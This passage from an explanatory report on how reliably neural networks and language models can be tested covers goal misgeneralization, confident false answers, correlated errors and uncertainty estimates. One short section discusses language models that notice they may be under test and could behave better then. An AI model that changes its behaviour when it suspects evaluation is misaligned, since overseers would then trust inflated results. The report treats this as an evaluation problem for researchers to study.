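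A low score could still come from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested for this by measuring how well agents did on the suspected substitute goal, which their training had never rewarded. In the game with chests, it counted keys in levels where the agent could reach at most three chests. The results suggest that the agents were still skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal.

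Making a model more capable is the usual remedy for failure, but it may not work if the model has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions. Better predictions should make the agent less likely to fail through incompetence. But if it values those consequences wrongly, better predictions could also make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

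More recent agents built on language models show a milder version of this failure. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always fetched the key to open a door that blocked its way. But useless objects that looked like goals also influenced its route. The researchers suspect that it had learned associations in training, such as between keys and progress in games.

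None of the checks in the temperature monitor would detect these failures. The agent keeps moving, so a watchdog timer would not run out, and it avoids obstacles, so a collision sensor would register nothing. Measuring the intended reward would expose the problem, but there may be no reliable way to measure it outside a game.

### Fluent false answers

Language models can give false answers in the same polished prose as true ones, even to ordinary questions. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. The model's average stated confidence in its answers to factual questions was 98.8 out of 100, and it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. About 68% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. When a question assumed something false, such as that a made-up thing exists,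 the model confidently invented an answer 69% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether a user could spot the errors. They took 3,019 highly confident answers and measured 15 features visible to a reader, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. They trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using only these features. Given one of each, it would rank the right answer higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For three other small models, the figure ranged from 54% to 64%. Larger models may do better, so these percentages may not hold for language models in general.

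When the researchers asked the model the same question several times, its wrong answers varied more than its right ones, which provided a warning sign. Withholding an answer when the samples disagreed reduced confidently invented answers from 75% to 3%, but it required extra computation and left more questions unanswered.

Other work has found signs of error inside the model. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), simple classifiers called probes read a network's internal activity and detected errors that the model's stated confidence missed. These warnings were harder to use, because prompting the model again after one corrected wrong reasoning and broke correct reasoning at similar rates. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) examined models' uncertainty about each successive piece of text as they worked through problems. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, this uncertainty predicted failure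 best before the reasoning was complete, and in the other nine the prediction kept improving to the end. Some models therefore produce signs of error, but a user who reads only the finished answer doesn't see them.

A correct answer can also conceal an error, which a test that scores only final answers will miss. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) checked the evidence used by agents that search text and images. Gemini 3.1, the most accurate of the four models, answered 61.3% of the questions correctly, but this fell to 54.0% after the researchers excluded answers that rested on problems such as wrong evidence or invented sources. The other three lost between 0.6 and 3 percentage points. Avižienis and colleagues would call these problems latent errors, since they are present and undetected but have not yet produced a wrong answer.

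## Is it the same problem as untested software, or a harder one?

The temperature monitor and the cyclone networks both gave ordinary-looking wrong answers in conditions that their developers had not covered. One can argue that they have the same problem:

1. A conventional program and a trained network are both deterministic functions that run on a digital computer.
2. People judge both by running them on a sample of inputs.
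3. A sample supports a claim about other inputs only with an added assumption that connects the two.
4. Therefore, relying on a network for unfamiliar inputs is the same problem as relying on a program in untested states.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but they are still deterministic if the random numbers are counted as an input, and many ordinary programs use random numbers too. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains why people describe even a deterministic program's failures with probabilities. A fault produces the same failure whenever the same input and state recur, but nobody knows exactly which inputs trigger it or which inputs users will supply. Both uncertainties apply equally to a network with fixed parameters. Zhao concludes that a language model "is still software" and that reliability keeps its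 old meaning, though it becomes much harder to model.

The statistics of testing support this view. Brewer's calculation for weapon safety subsystems applies equally to a network: if testers draw $n$ inputs independently from actual use and each has a chance $p$ of failing, they will see no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the chance is below $p$, they need enough tests to bring that probability down to 0.05:

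$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 119 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

Zhao uses 1 in 40 as an illustrative limit on serious failures by a model that handles customers' billing disputes. The formula has no term for how the function was made, so for modest targets like this, it is right to treat the two problems as the same. A network may even be easier to assess, but only because it fails much more often. If a classifier gets one image in 100 wrong, it will make about ten errors on a thousand labeled images, enough for a rough estimate, whereas the rarest faults in IBM's products each appeared about once in 5,000 years.

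The conclusion does not follow in general, though. A program that multiplies its input by three also satisfies the premises, and anyone can determine whether it is reliable with a couple of tests and a look at the code. Two claims can each need an added assumption, but the assumptions may differ or have unequal evidence behind them. Whether the network's problem is harder depends on what can justify each assumption.

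### What understanding the design adds

Engineers do not rely on testing alone for aircraft software. They also examine its design and construction, and this changes what the tests can support. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an observer who knows nothing about a program only a 1 in 11 chance of a failure-free run ten times as long as the last one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an observer whose examination of the design has already produced 95% confidence that the program contains no faults. Suppose that if it does contain faults, it fails at a constant rate $\lambda$. After $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $10n$ is

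$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\,e^{-11\lambda n}}{0.95 + 0.05\,e^{-\lambda n}}$$

Even with the least favorable value of $\lambda$, this figure is about 96%. A manufacturer can therefore start with a limited claim. A system may have to run for 10⁹ hours over the life of a fleet but only 10⁵ hours in its first year, and 10⁴ hours of testing can support a claim about that first year. Each year of service then supports the claim for the next.

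That 95% can't be the starting point for a typical image classifier, which makes errors in any test of reasonable size and so certainly contains faults. The same is true of most commercial software, which companies sell with known bugs. The relevant contrast is between networks and the fairly small class of programs that engineers write with this kind of examination in mind.

In 2005, analysts examined the American missile defense system to learn how an interceptor might launch by accident. Leveson describes the analysis using a fictional system because she could not publish the real design. The analysts looked for circumstances in which the fire control computer would send a "fire enable" command with no threat present. The specification required the computer to have at least one "active" track of an object first. But operators chose the rules for retiring old tracks and could switch off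 all of them. Every track would then stay active indefinitely, and a single mistaken command from an operator would enable firing with no threat present. Testers easily miss this sort of state, but the analysts found it by reading documents and interviewing the developers. The developers of a network could not answer such questions about its weights, because they did not choose them.

Leveson would bar AI from nuclear command altogether, and some of her best evidence comes from a conventional program, the Space Shuttle's onboard control software. It was highly complex for its time, yet it had extraordinarily few errors in flight. She attributes this to detailed requirements written before any code, realistic testing and code reviews, a staff that stayed with the project, and NASA's close control. If most software is unreliable because of poor practice, a customer who cares enough can insist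 on better. But in 2019 Leveson knew of no practice that would make AI trustworthy enough for nuclear command, and she expected none in the foreseeable future.

She also stresses that systems can fail when every component meets its requirements. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal. Its programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. This example weakens the idea that engineers fully understand conventional systems, but not her case against AI, because a network in nuclear command would make such interactions even harder to analyze. Leveson puts the software in a modern car at over 100 million lines, which would take a person about nine and a half years to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

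Engineers don't fully understand the 100 million lines of code in a car, although Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. But engineers can put the functions that prevent dangerous outcomes into a small part of a program, stop the rest from interfering with it, and examine that part thoroughly. Nobody has a dependable way to divide a large neural network like this, since the same weights may help it recognize plumes, wildfires and clouds.

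They accept part of the argument that the problem is the same. The general principles of assurance apply to AI as they do to other software, and engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the properties they require. But they consider it infeasible to know this about a learned component, so they would treat the component as an untrusted black box and rely on other components to check it. In mid-2025 they acknowledged that researchers had begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognizable concepts, but thought this still fell well short of what assurance requires.

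Developers can influence what a network learns only indirectly, by choosing its training data. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that must not discriminate by race. Removing race from the data may not work, because the model can use a substitute such as zip code. Assigning race at random during training may work better, but developers still cannot inspect the result as they would a rule in a program.

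Networks are also harder to repair. The Ariane investigators could point to a single faulty instruction. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's classifiers labeled her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the car never established her path. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a poor method of combining the sensors, which engineers could replace. But no single instruction had made a classifier change its answer from "vehicle" to "other", so engineers had none to correct.

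Developers usually respond to a network's errors by retraining it, which can change its behavior on any input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, trained networks to resist small disturbances to their inputs. For a standard set of small photographs, this raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 8.5% to 16.3%. In a ground robot that detects traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. Errors on handwritten digits fell slightly, so the harm is not inevitable. Correcting ordinary code can also break something else, but a programmer can see which lines have changed and which parts of the program use them.

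Other researchers try to assure the model itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this can provide strong guarantees. The best argument for this approach is that there may be no alternative. A self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, and a component that checks its perception may need a learned model too. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and see a place for both approaches. Many uses also don't require a failure rate below one in a billion. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the target on how well people do the job now, such as the divers who inspect underwater equipment.

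### Continuity and adversarial examples

Parnas trusted analog systems because small changes in their inputs cause small changes in their outputs. The scores that most networks compute also change continuously with the input, since each layer only multiplies, adds and applies a continuous function such as the ReLU. If engineers can trust a circuit between two measured points, perhaps they can trust a network on inputs between two test images.

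That depends on how steep the function is. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The output can then change by at most $L$ times as much as the input. Let $g(x)$ be the gap between the leading class's score and the next highest, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for that gap. The answer cannot change until the gap closes, so it is safe from any change to the input smaller than

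$$r = \frac{g(x)}{L}$$

One way to find a valid $L$ is to multiply the most that each layer can magnify a change. If each of ten layers can triple it, $L$ is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A gap of 2 then guarantees that the answer stays the same only for changes smaller than 0.00003. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no possible change to such an image. The smallest valid constant is usually much lower, because the layers rarely all magnify the same change by their maximum, but computing it for a large network is very difficult.

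Adversarial examples show that the steepness is a real problem and not only a weakness of the calculation. Take a simplified two-class model in which the gap is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet photograph, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising or lowering each number by 1/255 at random typically moves the gap by about 0.015. If an attacker instead chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight, the changes add up to

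$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

A gap of 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence, would become −0.9, and the model would switch to the other class. A person probably wouldn't notice either change to the picture. A network can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still misclassify an image almost identical to one it got right.

Bloomfield and Rushby list more alarming versions, including patterns that make a given classifier fail when laid over any image, and small stickers that make it misclassify real traffic signs. These examples refute the inference from continuity, but they provide little evidence of how often a network will fail by accident, because random disturbances seldom align with the weights.

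Testers of networks have one advantage over testers of programs. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that in real image collections, pictures with different right answers are always some distance apart. Half that distance is typically three to seven times as large as the disturbances researchers use in robustness tests, so a tester who knows the right answer for one picture also knows it for every picture very close to it. A program with a rule for amounts of at least 5,000 has no such margin, because the right treatment changes between 4,999 and 5,000.

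Researchers use this in network verification, which tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same throughout a small neighborhood of an input. One method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a unit computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each class's score. If the leading class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no input in the neighborhood can change the answer. But the method allows combinations of values that no single input could produce, so the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer and may become too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this by treating the question as a logic problem, but they don't scale well to large networks.

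A successful proof covers every input in the neighborhood, which testing could not do. But in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that such guarantees had scaled only to relatively simple systems and not, for example, to a self-driving car's object detector. Faster computers would not remove the other limits. For handwritten digits, Dong and colleagues use neighborhoods that extend 0.3 in each direction on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Spanning one pixel's range takes at least two neighborhoods, so covering every possible 784-pixel image would take at least 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

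A stable answer can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust. Proofs about the neighborhoods of labeled images also do not apply to the burning pipeline, because it is not close to any of those images.

### Operational profiles for learned models

Operational profiles connect tests to actual use in conventional software, and some researchers have carried them over to learned models. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that each should have only one right answer. They estimate how often real inputs fall into each cell, $\text{Op}_i$, and how often the network errs on inputs sampled from it, $\lambda_i$. The chance of an error on the next input is then

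$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

They demonstrated this on a small problem in which each input is a point in a square, divided into 62,500 cells. The network's error rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised the rate to 0.49%, because most of the errors were near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

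This result deserves some suspicion. The same network got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, and if those points represented actual use, as the method assumes of its data, the estimate should have been close to 1.8%. Dong and colleagues interpret the low average across cells as a sign that the network is robust. Part of the discrepancy may come from cells that contain no data, where the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the majority answer is a strong assumption where a network performs very badly. The method is weakest in these empty cells, which include the unfamiliar inputs for which a warning would be most useful.

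*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. Zhao, a co-author, reports that in their experiments GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The model will get about 87% of a user's questions right if nine-tenths of them resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, but only about 59% if the proportions are reversed. As with Bishop's reactor programs, the failure rate changes with the inputs even though the software stays the same.

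The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say it does not cover agents that carry memory from one task to the next. These agents' failures can depend on stored values, as the Patriot's did, and a series of related tasks provides less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

Zhao also points out that a language model's accuracy can depend on the format of a request, a problem that conventional programmers can often avoid. A programmer can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that it treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" alike. But in a study that Zhao cites, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A profile for a language model must therefore include how people phrase and format their requests, as well as what they ask for. Testers may have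 to start again when the provider changes the model, its instructions or the documents it can search.

No operational profile can assign a frequency to a kind of input that nobody has foreseen, whether the system is a program or a network. For Ariane 5, a profile based on Ariane 4's flights would have given the velocities that caused the failure a frequency of zero.

### Separate versions and separate models

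Building several versions and taking a majority vote reduces these difficulties, but much less if the versions sometimes fail on the same demands. If two components each fail once in 10,000 demands, and they fail independently, both will fail once in 100 million demands. If 1% of one component's failures coincide with failures of the other, both will fail once in a million demands, a hundred times as often.

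Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They used 27 versions of a program, written independently at two universities from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

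Learned models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
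| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A designer who picks the best models from several companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

These figures can't be compared directly with Knight and Leveson's result, which concerned how often versions failed together, because Kim and colleagues started with questions that both models had got wrong. But identical wrong answers are especially damaging in a vote. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, they outvote the correct model and the failure is silent, whereas if their wrong answers differ, all three models disagree and the system can report a problem.

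In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

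The models' confidence may not help identify wrong answers either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. That comparison covered only 46 questions, too few to rule out chance.

Independence is therefore a poor assumption for both programs and networks. Like Butler and Finelli, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence to the level that critical systems need. They suggest that some situations are hard to interpret, so all the components may fail on them together. They still expect diverse components to be more reliable than one alone, but it is difficult to show by how much.

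The two cases are also starting to overlap. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment with this. If the models that write the versions have learned the same errors, the versions may share faults.

### Models that recognize tests

Every statistical method described here assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as it would on the same task in actual use. Testers can't take this for granted with recent language models, some of which write, while working on a task, that it may be a test.

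A model can generate text suggesting that it is being tested without changing its behavior. But if it behaves better when it identifies an input as a likely test, the results will be too favorable, and more tests of the same kind will only make the biased estimate more precise. Testers would need to make tests indistinguishable from real use or collect evidence from real use. The problem mainly concerns language models and the agents built on them, since a classifier that processes one satellite image at a time has little information to distinguish a test from real use.

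Conventional software can also behave differently in tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. People wrote those instructions deliberately, and an investigator with access to the code could look for them. A language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and its developers have no such lines of code to find and delete.

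## Uncertainty estimates as a warning

The images a classifier receives in use are unlabeled, so a warning has to be computed without the correct labels. The option that needs the least extra computation is the confidence that the classifier already produces.

### The highest softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest of the softmax probabilities as a score:

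$$s(x) = \max_k\, p_k(x)$$

A system can score each input by how strongly the network favors one class over the others, then flag any input whose score falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether this method could find a classifier's errors on familiar inputs and, separately, whether it could find inputs that came from a different source.

The confidence scores could not be read as the probability that an answer was right. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 91% confidence on one kind of random noise and 86% on the real digits it got wrong. But its confidence was usually higher still when it was right, so ranking inputs by confidence was useful.

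Researchers measure the ranking with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. For a detector of unfamiliar inputs, it equals the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For error detection, the AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one.

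| What the network learned to classify | What the score had to find | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Its own errors | 0.97 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Its own errors | 0.93 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Its own errors | 0.87 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 |
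| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Text from weblogs | 0.61 |

The fifth row shows the noise that the model classified with 91% confidence. The score still ranked nine out of ten pairs correctly there. The weblogs were the hardest case, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that they were unusually close to the training data.

The AUROC covers every threshold, but a working system has to use one. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR@95. For example, if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 43%. A detector that guesses at random would let through 95%. Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are in use, although this affects what share of the alarms are false.

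### Temperature scaling

If the percentages are misleading, one remedy is to correct them. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were much more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

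$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 90%. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident when training continues after they classify almost every training image correctly. Further training can still reduce the measured error on those images by pushing the network's confidence in its answers closer to 100%. In one of their runs, this made the probabilities worse on new images but reduced the share of wrong answers from 29% to 27%. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy would therefore want to keep training.

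Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities afterwards. It divides every raw score by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out labeled examples. With $T = 2$, the satellite classifier's earlier scores of 3, 1 and 0 produce probabilities of 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, so its confidence in "missile plume" falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The answer stays the same because dividing the scores by a positive number does not change which is highest. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, this one adjustment reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

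Calibrated confidence shows a user how often answers like this one are right, which helps in deciding how much to rely on them, but it may do little to identify the wrong ones. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so the AUROC is the same before and after. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90% confidence for every image, but it would never give a useful warning.

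The method also assumes that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, as Guo and colleagues state.

### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

An image classifier may give smoke and cloud 50% each for different reasons. The image may be so blurred that even an expert couldn't tell which it shows. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and would remain however much data the developers collected. Or the image may be clear but of a kind that appeared only twice in training. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more. A single set of softmax probabilities does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

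Bayesian methods try to separate the two by considering many settings of the parameters instead of one. They give each setting $\theta$ a probability based on how well it fits the training data $D$, and average the predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, they run the same network many times with different units randomly switched off. In a deep ensemble, which is simpler still, they train several networks on the same data from different random starting parameters and average their outputs.

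The uncertainty of any set of probabilities can be measured by its entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and about 1.58 bits when three classes are equally likely. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with average prediction $\bar{p}$, the total splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

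The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, which measures how much the networks disagree. Manchingal (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that researchers often use mutual information for Bayesian networks but variance for ensembles, which makes the methods hard to compare.

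Suppose five networks classify three satellite images. The probabilities are in the order plume, wildfire, cloud.

| Image | The five predictions | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred smoke | All five: 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Unusual wildfire | Three: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01; two: 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Burning gas pipeline | Two: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01; two: 0.97, 0.02, 0.01; one: 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.002 |

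In the first two rows the split works as intended. The two images have similar total uncertainty, but only the second has uncertainty that more training data might reduce. All five networks are wrong about the pipeline, with an average confidence of 97%. Because they agree, its epistemic uncertainty is almost zero, and a rule that flagged disagreement would accept their answer.

The networks can agree on a wrong answer because they share their training data. Different starting parameters lead to different rules only where the data support several rules about equally well, so disagreement within an ensemble can be a useful warning of underspecification. If the data favor a wrong rule, as with the ink marks in the skin cancer photographs, every network is likely to learn it. All five satellite networks might have learned that anything narrow and steadily hot is a plume.

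### Calibration on shifted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on data increasingly far from the training distribution. They tested networks trained on ordinary photographs on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also tested classifiers of handwritten digits, newsgroup posts and clicks on advertisements.

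Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on photographs with little or no distortion, but its calibration error rose considerably as distortion increased. On the advertising data, where the researchers simulated shift by randomly replacing some categories, its probabilities were less accurate than the uncorrected network's.

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence using a single number, the temperature, which developers fix before use. Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence on familiar images, and noise lowers its accuracy to 60% but its average confidence only to 80%. A higher temperature would lower the average confidence to 60%, but developers would need labeled noisy images to find the right temperature.

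Ensembles did best on most measures, and their advantage generally grew as the shift increased. Five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty. Doubling the number of filters (the units that detect patterns in an image) in a single network gave no such improvement at medium or high levels of shift, so the benefit seems to come from combining different networks, not from the extra parameters.

Even so, the uncertainty estimates got worse under every method as the shift increased. When shown printed letters, the digit classifiers still gave confident answers under most methods. One Bayesian method, stochastic variational inference, was clearly better on the digits but hard to get working on larger datasets.

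These networks are small and old by today's standards, so the size of each effect may differ in newer models, which might also be better calibrated to begin with. But a temperature fitted to familiar data contains no information about unfamiliar data, whatever the size of the network.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will include the right answer. Developers set aside $n$ labeled examples that the network has not trained on. For each, they compute how much probability the network failed to give to the right answer:

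$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

They then choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the set includes every class whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \leq \hat{q} \,\}$$

With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. The satellite image with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 gets a set containing only "missile plume". An image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 gets both "missile plume" and "wildfire", a warning to the user that the network's output does not clearly favor either class.

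The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the examples, including the new one, would be equally probable in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any position from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. The network does not have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets. As long as exchangeability holds, the guarantee is much stronger than anything temperature scaling offers.

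Distribution shift breaks the condition. Suppose a new sensor produces grainier images, and the network gives the right class a probability below 0.2 on 30% of them. The sets will then include the right answer only 70% of the time, and they may look the same as before. Engineers can correct for covariate shift by weighting the held-out examples if they know how much more often each kind of input occurs in use than among those examples. They cannot know this for a source that nobody foresaw. No set can include the right answer for the burning pipeline, because burning pipelines are not one of the classes. Given the ensemble's average probabilities, the rule would return only "missile plume".

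The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If one image in a thousand shows a plume, the sets could omit the right answer for every plume and still include it for more than 90% of images overall. Developers can set a separate threshold for each class, but then they need enough examples of each. For a miss rate of $\alpha$, a useful threshold requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples, so a miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999 labeled plumes. With fewer, the rule has to include every class in every set.

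### An uncertain label and an unfamiliar input

All of these methods measure a model's uncertainty about which known label is right. Li and colleagues argue that this differs from uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution, and that treating the two as the same causes both false alarms on familiar inputs and failures to flag unfamiliar ones.

A network can be uncertain about a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct, and networks are much less certain about them than about other ImageNet photographs. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish these photographs from photographs of objects outside the training classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks trained on ImageNet were also as confident about images of striped textures, which are not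 among its classes, as about familiar photographs. Every score Li and colleagues tried did about as well as guessing on the striped textures.

To see how common such failures are, the researchers tested 14 networks trained or adapted to classify ImageNet photographs on three collections of unfamiliar images. Using the highest softmax probability as the score, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the networks accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. With each of three other scores computed from their outputs, they accepted more than 60%. Larger models did better. The largest, which was first trained on an internet-scale collection of images, still accepted between about a third and 56%, depending on the score and the collection.

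They found the same problem with text. The language model BART was trained on sentence pairs from many genres to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. It got 96.3% of familiar pairs right. On pairs based on image captions, its uncertainty scores had an FPR@95 between 0.95 and 0.957. Guessing would give 0.95, so the scores were useless for recognizing the new source. For pairs based on Wikipedia questions, Li and colleagues report a figure above 0.92 in their main text, but their detailed results range from 0.826 to 0.884.

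Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty does not avoid the problem. It should be high wherever training data are scarce, but it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, a model could become certain of its parameters and still receive unfamiliar inputs. They trained the last layer of a network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian approximation to represent uncertainty about that layer's parameters. As they added training images, the uncertainty shrank and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until the method did about as well as an ordinary network with one setting of its parameters.

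The argument about unlimited data does not hold for every model. In the earlier example of underspecification, where the two inputs were always equal in training, more data of the same kind would never determine the individual weights, so a Bayesian method could remain uncertain about cases where the two inputs differ. Epistemic uncertainty disappears only where the data determine the parameters. This doesn't help the satellite classifier, because a million more plumes, wildfires and clouds might determine the boundary between those classes very precisely without including a single burning pipeline.

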